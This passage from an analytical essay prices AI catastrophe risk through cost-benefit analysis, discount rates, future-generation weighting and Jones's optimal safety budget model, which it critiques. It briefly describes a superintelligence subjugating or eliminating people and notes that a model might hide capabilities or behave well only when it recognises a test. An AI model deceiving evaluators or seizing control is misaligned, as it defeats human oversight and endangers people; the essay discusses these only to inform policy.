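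Thompson then considers cases where humans have progressively less power. If they can't punish a superintelligence but can move to a rival's territory, one that takes too much will lose its producers. If there is only one superintelligence and they can't leave, a patient one will still get more over time by taxing a productive population than by taking everything at once. And if it has no lasting interest in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, so that it has to pay in advance for goods it can't steal because they don't exist yet. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and it is short-sighted.

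The standard reply is that people use resources the AI wants. Once people can't punish the AI, Thompson's argument works only if what they produce is worth more to it than the land, energy and materials they use. That may be true for some years, while AI needs people to build its chips and power plants. But a superintelligence with its own automated mines and factories would have little reason to keep zinc miners alive. A patient one would then be more dangerous, because it would value the long-run use of their land.

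Being taxed forever by a machine would also count as a catastrophe under AI Impacts' and Gan's definitions. Thompson's argument therefore lowers the probability of extinction more than the probability of losing control. This affects the valuation because the value of a statistical life covers deaths but not subjugation.

### From a forecast to deaths and dollars

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the tournament's results. For AI catastrophe by 2050, the calculation for the United States goes like this:

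1. The superforecasters' probability is 0.73 percent. At least 10 percent of people die in such a catastrophe, so each person's risk of death is at least 0.073 percent.
2. With a US population of about 375 million in 2050, that is about 274,000 expected deaths.
3. A policy that removes 1 percent of this risk avoids about 2,740 of them.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $19.2 billion.
5. Discounting at 3 percent a year from 2050 back to 2022 reduces this to $8.4 billion.

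Step 1 treats every catastrophe as if it killed exactly 10 percent of people, though some would kill everyone. Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. An analyst can therefore split the superforecasters' 0.73 percent into a 0.03 percent chance of extinction and a 0.70 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of people but falls short of extinction.

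| By 2050 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, including extinction | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI extinction | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Expected US deaths | 375,000 | 5.6 million |
| Value of removing 1% of the risk | $11.5 billion | $171 billion |

The benefit is about 15 times as large with the experts' forecasts as with the superforecasters'. Going from the bottom to the top of the Transportation Department's range for the value of a life multiplies the benefit by only 2.4.

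Removing 1 percent of the risk is different from lowering it by 1 percentage point. The superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73 percent. If they are right, no policy could lower it by a full point. On their estimate of 0.01 percent by 2030, AI measures alone could not achieve even the 0.1-point cut by that date that Shulman and Thornley assume for their whole package.

### What a dollar or a month of safety work buys

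If removing 1 percent of the risk is worth $11.5 billion, analysts still need to know whether that much money could remove it. This depends on mitigation effectiveness, which is how much a given amount of spending lowers the probability of catastrophe. For a slowdown, they need to know safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of later models.

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. He fits his own figure to the AI Futures Project's judgments, while Jones assumes a curve that relates spending to risk. Amodei thinks that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years ago. He may well be right, but we still wouldn't know how many months of research would halve the hazard.

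Experiments on safety methods measure only how much a fix changes the rate of a specified failure. Researchers choose a failure, such as a model lying about whether it has finished a task, and count how often it happens in a set of tests before and after applying the fix. Some researchers now have AI systems do much of this work, which could speed up research a great deal but doesn't change what the experiments measure.

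Getting from there to a fall in the risk of catastrophe takes several more numbers. Suppose that a fix removes 90 percent of a failure in tests, and that an analyst puts the total risk at 10 percent:

- If a fifth of the risk comes from this kind of failure, the fix could remove 1.8 points.
- If it works half as well on later, more capable models, that falls to 0.9 points.
- If developers responsible for two-thirds of the risk adopt it, 0.6 points are left.

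Only the 90 percent figure comes from the experiment. The true effect could be even smaller if the fix makes a company confident enough to release a more dangerous model sooner. Testing the fix on the next generation of models would replace one of the guesses with a measurement.

The tests can also mislead. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators can look only for dangers they have thought of, and that a model may conceal what it can do. A model that learned to behave well only when it recognised a test would wrongly appear to have been fixed.

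The value of a given piece of research also depends on the starting risk. If the research halves the hazard throughout a period, a 75 percent risk falls to 50 percent, and a second halving would bring it to 29 percent. A 1 percent risk falls to about 0.5 percent after the first halving. Because the same research removes 25 percentage points of risk in one case and about half a point in the other, an analyst can't take a percentage-point reduction from a pessimist's model and apply it to an optimist's probability.

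### Pricing scenarios as insurers do

Carpenter and colleagues propose estimating AI risk from detailed stories about how things could go wrong. They base this on an exercise that the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sets for insurers. One version describes a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium across the city. Insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' injuries.

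For AI, an agency would write a scenario and send it to a group of underwriters. They would estimate its probability over a given period and the loss if it happened, and update their estimates as real events occurred. The agency would combine their answers into a new estimate of the risk, publish it with the scenario, and repeat the process with another scenario. Each round would put a price on a harm that nobody had imagined before, whereas relying only on past events would put the risk of any unprecedented AI disaster at zero.

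In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent that is cheap to make, and leaves it in 20 New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. Suppose underwriters put the chance of this attack at 1 in 1,000 a year and expected it to kill 1,000 people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $10 billion and the expected loss $10 million a year.

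The agency could then ask the underwriters to reprice the scenario, assuming that AI models refuse to help choose such chemicals. If the chance fell to 1 in 4,000, the safeguard would be worth $7.5 million a year in this scenario alone. Comparing the two prices would give an estimate of how much one specific measure reduces the risk, which a survey about human extinction can't provide.

The underwriters' numbers would still be judgments. A vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is, although Carpenter and colleagues expect the detail to restrain pessimism by exposing implausible steps. Adding up overlapping scenarios would count some harms twice, and the total would leave out harms nobody thought of. An insurer can check its hurricane estimates against the next season's claims, but it could never check an extinction estimate that way, and extinction accounts for about three-quarters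 of the expected deaths in the XPT experts' forecasts for 2050.

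## Discounting, future people and benefits shared between countries

In Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, a 7 percent discount rate removes about half of the package's benefit. An analyst needs a reason for choosing that rate over a lower one.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists often justify a discount rate with the Ramsey rule, which goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. It assumes that people will be richer later, so an extra dollar will do them less good, and that society would rather have good things sooner. The derivation takes four steps:

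1. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, then after t years people consume (1 + g)^t times as much as they do now.
2. If the curvature of utility is η, an extra dollar does 1 ÷ (1 + g)^(ηt) times as much good after t years as it does today.
3. Pure time preference, δ (delta), is the part of the discount rate that gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. It divides the result by a further (1 + δ)^t.
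4. A discount rate r divides a benefit by (1 + r)^t, so 1 + r must equal (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^η.

When the rates are small, this is very close to a simple sum:

**r = δ + ηg**

The table uses the exact formula from step 4, with pure time preference set at 0.5 percent. It compares growth of 2 percent a year, which is normal for a rich country, with the 10 percent that Jones considered for advanced AI.

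| Growth | Curvature | Discount rate | $1 in 10 years is worth | $1 in 30 years is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2.5% | 78 cents | 48 cents |
| 2% | 2 | 4.6% | 64 cents | 26 cents |
| 10% | 1 | 10.6% | 37 cents | 5 cents |
| 10% | 2 | 21.6% | 14 cents | 0.3 cents |

Thirty years of 10 percent annual growth would make people 17 times as rich. Anyone who expects this should give little weight to an extra dollar 30 years from now, whether a safety policy protects that dollar or a slowdown costs it.

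The rule works only for policies too small to change economic growth. A long pause in AI development might determine whether the economy grows at 2 percent or 10 percent, in which case no single discount rate applies. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend against relying on a standard rate for "transformational" projects, partly because such projects may affect growth. An analyst should instead estimate people's welfare in each year with and without the policy, and compare the totals.

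### Why later years of life are different

The UK government leaves growth out of the discount rate it uses for health, because a richer person gains less from an extra dollar but not from an extra year of life. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a standard rate of 3.5 percent, made up of 0.5 percentage points for pure time preference, 1 for catastrophic risk and 2 for growth. Without the growth part, the rate for effects on health and life is 1.5 percent.

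Freeman and Groom would drop the separate health rate. They would convert health into money in each year, let its value rise with incomes, and then discount it like anything else. The two methods give nearly the same answer. Suppose a life is worth $10 million today and its value rises 2 percent a year. In 30 years it will be worth $18.1 million, or $6.5 million after discounting at the standard 3.5 percent rate. Discounting $10 million over 30 years at the health rate gives $6.4 million.

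It is a mistake to mix the two by holding the value of a life at $10 million and discounting it at 3.5 percent, which gives only $3.6 million. Shulman and Thornley do something similar when they apply a 7 percent rate to a fixed $7 million a life. If that value rose by 2 percent a year, their benefit would be about $787 billion rather than $646 billion, so the simplification understates their case.

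Fast growth makes the mistake much worse. With 10 percent growth and a curvature of 1, saving a life 30 years from now is worth about $0.5 million today if the value of a life is fixed at $10 million. If that value keeps pace with income, the figure is $8.6 million. If it rises more slowly than income, as in the lower estimates that Martin and Pindyck cite, the figure is $2.1 million to $2.7 million. Freeman and Groom want better evidence on how the value of a life changes with income, and that evidence matters more if AI is forecast to cause rapid growth.

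### The official rates

US agencies discount the costs and benefits of regulations under Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, agencies report results at both 3 percent, based on how people trade present consumption for future consumption, and 7 percent, based on the return on private investment. In November 2023 OMB replaced these with a single rate of 2 percent, which fell gradually to 1.1 percent for effects in the 2160s, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. President Trump told OMB to reinstate the 2003 version in a January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, so the rates are again 3 and 7 percent.

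A different document, Circular A-94, covers government programmes. In April 2025, OMB's director also revoked the 2023 version of that circular and restored the 1992 version, which has a base discount rate of 7 percent (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Analysis of a federal AI safety programme would therefore start from 7 percent, while an agency proposing a rule to slow AI development would report results at both 3 and 7 percent. OMB also publishes lower rates every year, but these are not for regulations or public investment (OMB, 2026).

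In September 2026 the UK Treasury announced that it would cut its discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent and promised details with the October budget, Parashuraman reported for Reuters. Freeman and Groom had recommended 3 percent in June. They also recommended 1.5 percent for "social insurance projects", which protect society against severe disasters. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. They do not mention AI safety, but it seems to qualify.

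Here is what $1 trillion of future benefit is worth today at each of these rates:

| Rate | Status | Ten years away | Fifty years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US regulations, 2023 version, revoked | $820 billion | $372 billion |
| 3% | US regulations, lower rate | $744 billion | $228 billion |
| 7% | US regulations, higher rate; US programmes | $508 billion | $34 billion |
| 3.5%, then 3% after year 30 | UK standard, February 2026 guidance | $709 billion | $197 billion |
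| 1.5%, then about 1.3% after year 30 | UK health, February 2026 guidance | $862 billion | $496 billion |
| 1.5%, then 1% after year 30 | UK social insurance, recommended | $862 billion | $524 billion |

Using a discount rate of 2 percent instead of 7 percent multiplies the present value of a benefit ten years away by 1.6, and that of a benefit fifty years away by 11. For a catastrophe that might happen this decade, the discount rate therefore matters much less than the probability.

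### When nobody knows the right rate

Suppose that the right discount rate is equally likely to be 2 percent or 7 percent, and that whichever is right will apply permanently. To find the expected value of the benefit today, the analyst should discount it at each rate and average the two results, rather than discount it once at the average rate of 4.5 percent.

At discount rates of 2 and 7 percent, $1 trillion in fifty years is worth $372 billion and $34 billion today, for an average of $203 billion. A constant rate of 3.2 percent would give the same result. The equivalent constant rate is 4.2 percent over ten years and 2.4 percent over 200 years. The further away the benefit is, the less the 7 percent case adds to the average, so the value of a very distant benefit depends almost entirely on the chance that the rate is low.

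This is why the UK discount rate falls after 30 years. Freeman and Groom tested the argument on UK consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth are too small and too brief to justify much of a fall. The possibility that growth settles at a permanently different level does justify one, and they estimate that it lowers the rate by 0.75 percentage points at a horizon of 100 years.

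AI makes future growth much more uncertain, because it might raise growth permanently or barely change it. An analyst who gives each outcome an even chance should use a low discount rate for benefits in the next century, because extra money will be valuable then mainly if AI has barely changed growth, leaving people less rich.

### Counting the same risk twice

The standard UK discount rate includes 1 percent for catastrophic risk, separate from the parts for growth and impatience. This covers disasters and other unpredictable events that analysts normally leave out. Someone assessing AI safety can't leave them out, because catastrophe is the subject of the analysis.

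If an analyst assumes a 1 percent chance of AI catastrophe each year, people have a 74 percent chance of getting through the next 30 years. Multiplying a health benefit in 30 years by 0.74 and then discounting it at the UK health rate of 1.5 percent makes it worth 47 percent of the same benefit today. But 1 percentage point of that rate already accounts for catastrophes, so this counts catastrophe risk twice. Keeping the 0.74 multiplier and lowering the rate to 0.5 percent makes the benefit worth 64 percent.

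Counting the hazard only in the discount rate would be worse. A safety programme that halved the yearly hazard would raise the chance of getting through 30 years from 74 to 86 percent. That increase is the purpose of the programme, but an analysis with a fixed discount rate would miss it. The analysis should instead include the hazard in the probabilities, which can change with policy.

Freeman and Groom keep the 1 percent but justify it differently. Most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the money least, so their benefits should be discounted at a slightly higher rate. Benefits that arrive in a disaster should be discounted at a lower rate, which is how Freeman and Groom get 1.5 percent. This adjustment too is easy to count twice, so an analyst who has already given extra weight to a dollar received during a disaster should not also use the lower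 rate.

AI safety also may not warrant the full reduction. The case for the reduction depends on disasters striking when people are poor. A pandemic makes people poorer, but AI may become most dangerous just when it has made people rich.

### Which future people count

Discounting adjusts for when a benefit arrives. It doesn't settle whether the nonexistence of all later generations, which extinction would cause, counts as a loss.

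The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever policy the government chooses. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills the people alive at the time, and the absence of later generations is not a loss. Shulman and Thornley's package still passes a cost-benefit test when they count only Americans alive today. The view is harder to apply to the distant future, because a large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. In practice, most analysts who apply this view count only people alive today.

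The impersonal view also counts the welfare of people who may or may not come to exist. If their lives would be good, preventing those lives is a loss, and extinction would prevent a great many of them.

A government can also take a middle course and count future people as much as its citizens want it to. Shulman and Thornley call this altruistic willingness to pay, an idea they borrow from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein. Citizens are worse off when governments ignore their moral commitments, so a cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold those commitments. In one precedent, the US Justice Department counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

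Even a little altruism would pay for something. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on measures that mainly benefit later generations. Shulman and Thornley have in mind refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. (Jones does something comparable when he adds one future generation to his spending model, which raises the best budget.)

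One objection is that people who care about others' benefits also care about others' costs, so counting only the benefits would lead to overspending. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations won't have to pay for the refuges, so no costs to them are being left out. A more practical problem is that nobody knows how much people are willing to pay. In one survey they cite, 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they told people to assume a much better future. Answers that change this much with the question would be an unreliable basis for a budget.

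### The argument from a very long future

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that, on the impersonal view, safety matters far more than developing technology as fast as possible. He argued this even though, if humanity could one day settle other star systems, every year of delay would mean losing an enormous number of lives that people could have lived in that year.

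Bostrom reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, postponing it by one year loses a billionth of it. A cut of 1 percentage point in the risk of losing it altogether gains a hundredth of it, or 10 million years' worth. He concluded that a 1-point cut in existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 1 in a billion.

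This depends heavily on the future being long. If Shulman and Thornley's 17 percent risk of catastrophe per century continued forever and every catastrophe were final, humanity would last about another 540 years on average. A 1-percentage-point cut in risk today would then be worth about five years of delay. Expecting millions of years means believing that humanity will get through a dangerous period and then be very safe for a very long time. Many people who worry about AI believe this, but it is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

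Pure time preference has a similar effect. At a rate of 0.5 percent a year, an endless future with constant welfare is worth only about 200 times as much as the present year, so the 1-point cut would be worth around two years of delay.

Bostrom's supporters would reply that there is no good reason to care less about people because they live later. At a discount rate of 3 percent, one death today would count for as much as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years, which is very hard to defend. The Treasury accepts part of this argument in its guidance, which cites the Stern Review, a 2006 study of climate change for the UK government. The review found it unethical to use pure time preference when a policy irreversibly takes a lot of wealth from future people. For horizons beyond 50 years, analysts therefore have to show a second set of results without it. Freeman and Groom would have analysts report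 the undiscounted benefits for each period instead, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

### Does the argument ask too much?

Shulman and Thornley want governments to do far more about catastrophic risk, but they think Bostrom's style of argument is the wrong one to give them because it "overshoots". If the loss of future generations would outweigh everything else, they argue, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny cuts in risk.

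Shulman and Thornley suggest that such a government might, for example, pay researchers large salaries to stay out of fields with even a very small chance of causing extinction. It could also build colonies deep underground and cut the residents off from the world permanently, so that somebody would be left to restart civilisation. To pay for this it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts, and its caution about new technology would leave people without some cures. Voters would remove any government that tried this, and Shulman and Thornley also think it would be wrong for a government to impose such a policy on citizens who reject it.

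They add that little would be lost by using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it would already fund the best measures. Further measures would add less and less, partly because they overlap. In their example, there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered virus escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escaped virus destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape, and an early-warning system would halve the chance that an escaped virus destroys civilisation. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

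One reply is that a demanding conclusion can still be true. Shulman and Thornley could accept that, because their claim is about what a democracy can use as a guide, not about what is right. Another reply is that few people who care about the far future hold the premise in its extreme form. Someone can think that extinction would be much worse than the deaths it causes and still believe that strong duties to the living limit what governments may demand. They could support more spending than a standard cost-benefit test allows without supporting underground colonies.

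The claim that little would be lost is the most doubtful part when it comes to slowing AI down. It is plausible for research, testing and monitoring, which are cheap enough to pass an ordinary test. A long slowdown is different. It could be one of the most effective ways to reduce the risk, and most of its cost would fall on people alive today, some of whom would die waiting for treatments. It might fail a test that counts only them and pass easily on the impersonal view. The weight that future people get is therefore a much bigger question for a slowdown than for a safety budget. (Discounting also affects when to launch a powerful AI system, which is part of the problem of choosing how long to delay.)

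Shulman and Thornley want people who hold the impersonal view to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, in private as well as in public. These people may still persuade other citizens to care more about the future, and the government can then spend what those citizens are willing to pay. The commitment is probably also good tactics, since voters would have reason to distrust a safety movement that used one standard in public and another in private.

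### Who pays for a safer world

A lower risk of global catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits, including people who paid nothing, and protecting one country doesn't reduce the protection of others. Markets and governments both tend to supply too little of public goods. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a cost-benefit test that counts only Americans leaves out about 96 percent of the lives at stake.

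Shulman and Thornley's $1 trillion measure is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so it fails a cost-benefit test for that country alone, but it could pass for a coalition that split the cost. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's annual output of $111 trillion. If each country values the cut in risk in proportion to its output, a rough estimate of the measure's value to the world is $2.6 trillion. If every country also paid in proportion to its output, the American share would be $253 billion. A smaller coalition would be enough for the measure to pay for itself if the United States' partners had a combined output of about $15 trillion, which is less than the European Union's.

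The trouble is that each country does best if the others pay:

| What happens | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody funds it | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The US funds it alone | $646 billion | $1,000 billion | −$354 billion |
| All countries share the cost | $646 billion | $253 billion | +$393 billion |
| The other countries fund it | $646 billion | $0 | +$646 billion |

If other countries will fund the measure anyway, the United States saves $253 billion by staying out. Every other country can make the same calculation, and if enough of them do, nobody funds a measure that is worth more than twice its cost. An agreement can prevent this if it takes effect only once enough countries have signed, because each country then knows that staying out could prevent the agreement from taking effect.

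US rules on whose benefits count have changed and then changed back, as the discount rates have. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies focus on benefits and costs to people in the United States. OMB's 2023 revision expanded the guidance to cover effects on noncitizens living abroad (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023) and set out situations in which agencies might include those effects in their main results. Now that the 2003 version is back, an agency would normally assess the $1 trillion measure at $646 billion and reject it.

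Counting benefits to foreigners would change that result, and there is a strong moral case for doing so, but it would not solve the free-rider problem. An agency that counted the full $2.6 trillion in global benefits would recommend that the United States pay the whole $1 trillion. That would leave American taxpayers $354 billion worse off and give other countries less reason to contribute.

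## Calculating how much to spend on safety

Shulman and Thornley check whether a particular government safety programme is worth its price, while Jones looks for the government safety budget at which another dollar would no longer be worth spending. Finding that budget requires knowing much more about what the money would achieve.

### Testing a fixed package

Under cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a benefit worth $646 billion. It would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, at a cost to the government of about $2.2 million each.

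Very little of the money goes on AI:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefence | $176.4 billion |
| A network that watches waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |

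These items add up to $319.6 billion, so a budget of $400 billion leaves room for overruns.

The pandemic measures would be worth buying even if nobody feared a global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1 percent a year. Cutting that risk to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion. There is no similar record for AI, so the case for the AI measures has to rest on lowering the chance of something that has never happened.

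With the cautious inputs, the AI measures break even if they lower the risk by about 1 in 65,000. This threshold changes with the value of a life and the discount rate, but not enough to matter much. Shulman and Thornley also try a standard from medicine, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life weighted by its quality. US analysts often cite $50,000 per QALY as the most a treatment should cost. That figure dates from the mid-1990s, and adjusting it for inflation and growth would raise it above $100,000.

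| How lives are valued | Discount rate | Break-even for $400 billion | Break-even for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.8 million per life | 3% | 0.025 points | 1 in 160,000 |
| $7 million per life | 7% | 0.062 points | 1 in 65,000 |
| $100,000 per QALY | 7% | 0.097 points | 1 in 41,000 |
| $50,000 per QALY | 7% | 0.19 points | 1 in 21,000 |

The package as a whole fails a cost-benefit test at $50,000 per QALY, unless it lowers the risk by more than the cautious estimate of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still pass.

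People have little feeling for numbers as small as 1 in 65,000, so they can easily agree that $10 billion could change something by that much. It is more useful to ask what share of the risk the money would have to remove. Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent over a century, which Shulman and Thornley use, is about 1 percent per decade if the risk is constant. The AI measures would then need to remove about 1/680 of that risk. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 percent. On that estimate, the same $10 billion would have to remove about 15 percent of the risk, even if every such catastrophe killed 5 billion people. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate could reasonably doubt that the programme would remove that much.

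### The rule for the best budget

Passing a break-even test doesn't tell a government whether to spend $10 billion or $100 billion. Jones works out the best budget by imagining a typical person who divides their income between consumption and safety:

1. One more dollar for safety means one dollar less to consume.
2. If everybody spends that extra dollar, each person's risk of death falls slightly. Multiplying the fall by the VSL gives the benefit in dollars.
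3. At the best budget, the last dollar brings a benefit of exactly one dollar. If the VSL is $10 million, the last dollar per person must therefore cut each person's risk by 1 in 10 million.
4. Multiplying both sides of that equation by spending and dividing by consumption gives Jones's rule.

**Spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The rule measures the value of life in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so $10 million is worth about 180 years. Jones takes a risk of 1 percent and supposes that effectiveness is at least 0.01:

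**0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%**

Jones has no data to support an effectiveness of 0.01, though the figure seems modest, since doubling the budget would only reduce a 1 percent risk to about 0.993 percent. The New York Fed economist Danial Lashkari questions this step in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. If the true figure is 0.001, the budget falls to 0.18 percent. The rule is also slightly circular, because effectiveness depends on how much society already spends. To solve for the budget, Jones needs a curve that relates total spending to risk.

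### Jones's curve and his results

His curve can be written like this:

**Risk = R × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − k)^S]**

R is the risk without spending, f is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and k is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. S is total spending, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, R is 1 percent and f and k are both one half, so spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and no amount of spending could reduce it below 0.5 percent.

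Jones also assumes that spending lasts for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The curvature of utility is 2, the discount rate is about 1 percent a year, and future generations count for nothing. With these inputs he finds that the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. He then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best budget, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
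|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Five years until the risk arrives | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until it arrives | 10.2% | 0.62% |
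| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget is lower than in the baseline both when safety spending is less effective and when it is more effective. There is less reason to pay for safety work that achieves little, and when the work achieves a lot, society can get most of the benefit for less money.

Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also runs 10 million simulations, drawing each input uniformly at random from a range. The risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, and spending can remove between 0 and 100 percent of it. Spending a year's GDP eliminates between 0 and 99 percent of that removable risk. The VSL ranges from $5 million to $15 million, and the risk arrives in 5 to 20 years. The best budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in 33.1 percent of the simulations and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the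 average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), makes the same main claim as the working paper, that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year. The working paper refers to risks over the next decade, and the published chapter to risks over the next decade or two. In January 2026 Jones repeated the average of about 8 percent to Stanford's business school, where Gilson (2026) put 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

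### When the best budget is zero

Jones shows that, as an approximation, society should spend nothing if

**k × T × W < 1**

T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline value of a 40-year-old's life is $7.5 million by the time the risk arrives, because ten of their remaining forty years have passed. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. W is therefore half of 1 percent of 120, or 0.6, and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. The best budget would be zero if either f or k were a fifth as large, which would reduce the product to 0.6, or if the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

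The T in this condition looks like a serious mistake. It appears because the model adds up the effects of ten years of spending but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. On Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, and spending a whole year's GDP removes only half of that risk. Society would be paying a year's GDP for a benefit worth 0.3 of a year's GDP, and spreading the payment over ten years doesn't make it a better deal.

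The 15.8 percent figure has the same problem. Spending that share of GDP every year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The figure also conflicts with Jones's simpler estimate that removing a 1 percent risk entirely might justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year, because removing a third of the risk can't be worth more than removing all of it.

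Counting the lost consumption in all ten years changes the baseline answer from 15.8 percent to zero. It would also raise the share of simulations in which the best budget is zero from one in three to roughly five in six. Lashkari and another economist, Judith Chevalier, do not mention the problem in their written comments on the paper, but anyone can check it from the published inputs.

Jones's results are still useful to people who think the risk is much higher than 1 percent. In the ten-year cases, undercounting the cost tenfold has the same effect on the best budget as overstating the risk tenfold. Within his model, the best budget is therefore 8.3 percent of GDP a year for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who considers a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable, could defend Jones's baseline budget if he also accepted the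 curve.

Another weakness of the 8.1 percent average is that each simulation finds the best budget for someone who knows the true inputs. A government has to choose one budget without knowing them. It should pick the budget with the highest expected net benefit across all the simulations, which isn't the same as averaging the best budget from each one.

### What different budgets would need to achieve

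We can use break-even analysis to test Jones's budgets without relying on his curve. The table includes 340 million American lives at about $6.8 million each, which is Jones's $7.5 million discounted over ten years. It also shows how much each budget would lower the risk according to his baseline curve.

| Yearly budget, for ten years | Share of US GDP | Fall in risk needed | Fall on Jones's baseline curve |
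|---|---|---|---|
| $1.85 billion | 0.006% | 0.0008 points | 0.0002 points |
| $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.004 points | 0.001 points |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 0.04 points | 0.01 points |
| $310 billion | 1% | 0.13 points | 0.03 points |
| $4.9 trillion | 15.8% | 2.1 points | 0.33 points |

No budget, however small, passes a cost-benefit test on Jones's curve, but the curve is probably too pessimistic about small budgets. It implies that $100 billion spread over ten years would remove only about a thousandth of the total risk, and that the first billion dollars would reduce risk hardly more than the hundredth billion. Real research programmes usually start with the most promising projects, so the first few billion dollars should reduce risk much more than later billions. If the curve were steep at first, some spending would be justified even at a 1 percent risk, though much less than 15.8 percent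 of GDP.

The reduction in risk needed to justify a budget is a more useful guide. If the risk is 1 percent, a budget of $10 billion a year has to remove about 1/230 of it. That seems achievable, and the budget would be several times what philanthropists now spend. A budget of 1 percent of GDP has to remove about an eighth of the same risk, which is much harder to believe without evidence that safety research works. If the risk is 10 percent, that budget has to remove only about 1/75 of it. The case for spending 1 percent of GDP is therefore weak unless one expects a high risk.

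In slides from August 2025, Jones also gives a smaller figure, calling it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion. To be worthwhile, a single payment of that size would have to lower the risk by about 0.004 percentage points, and spending that much every year for a decade would have to lower it by ten times as much. The single payment is much easier to defend, and it would still be a very large increase in safety spending.

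### Covid-19 as a benchmark

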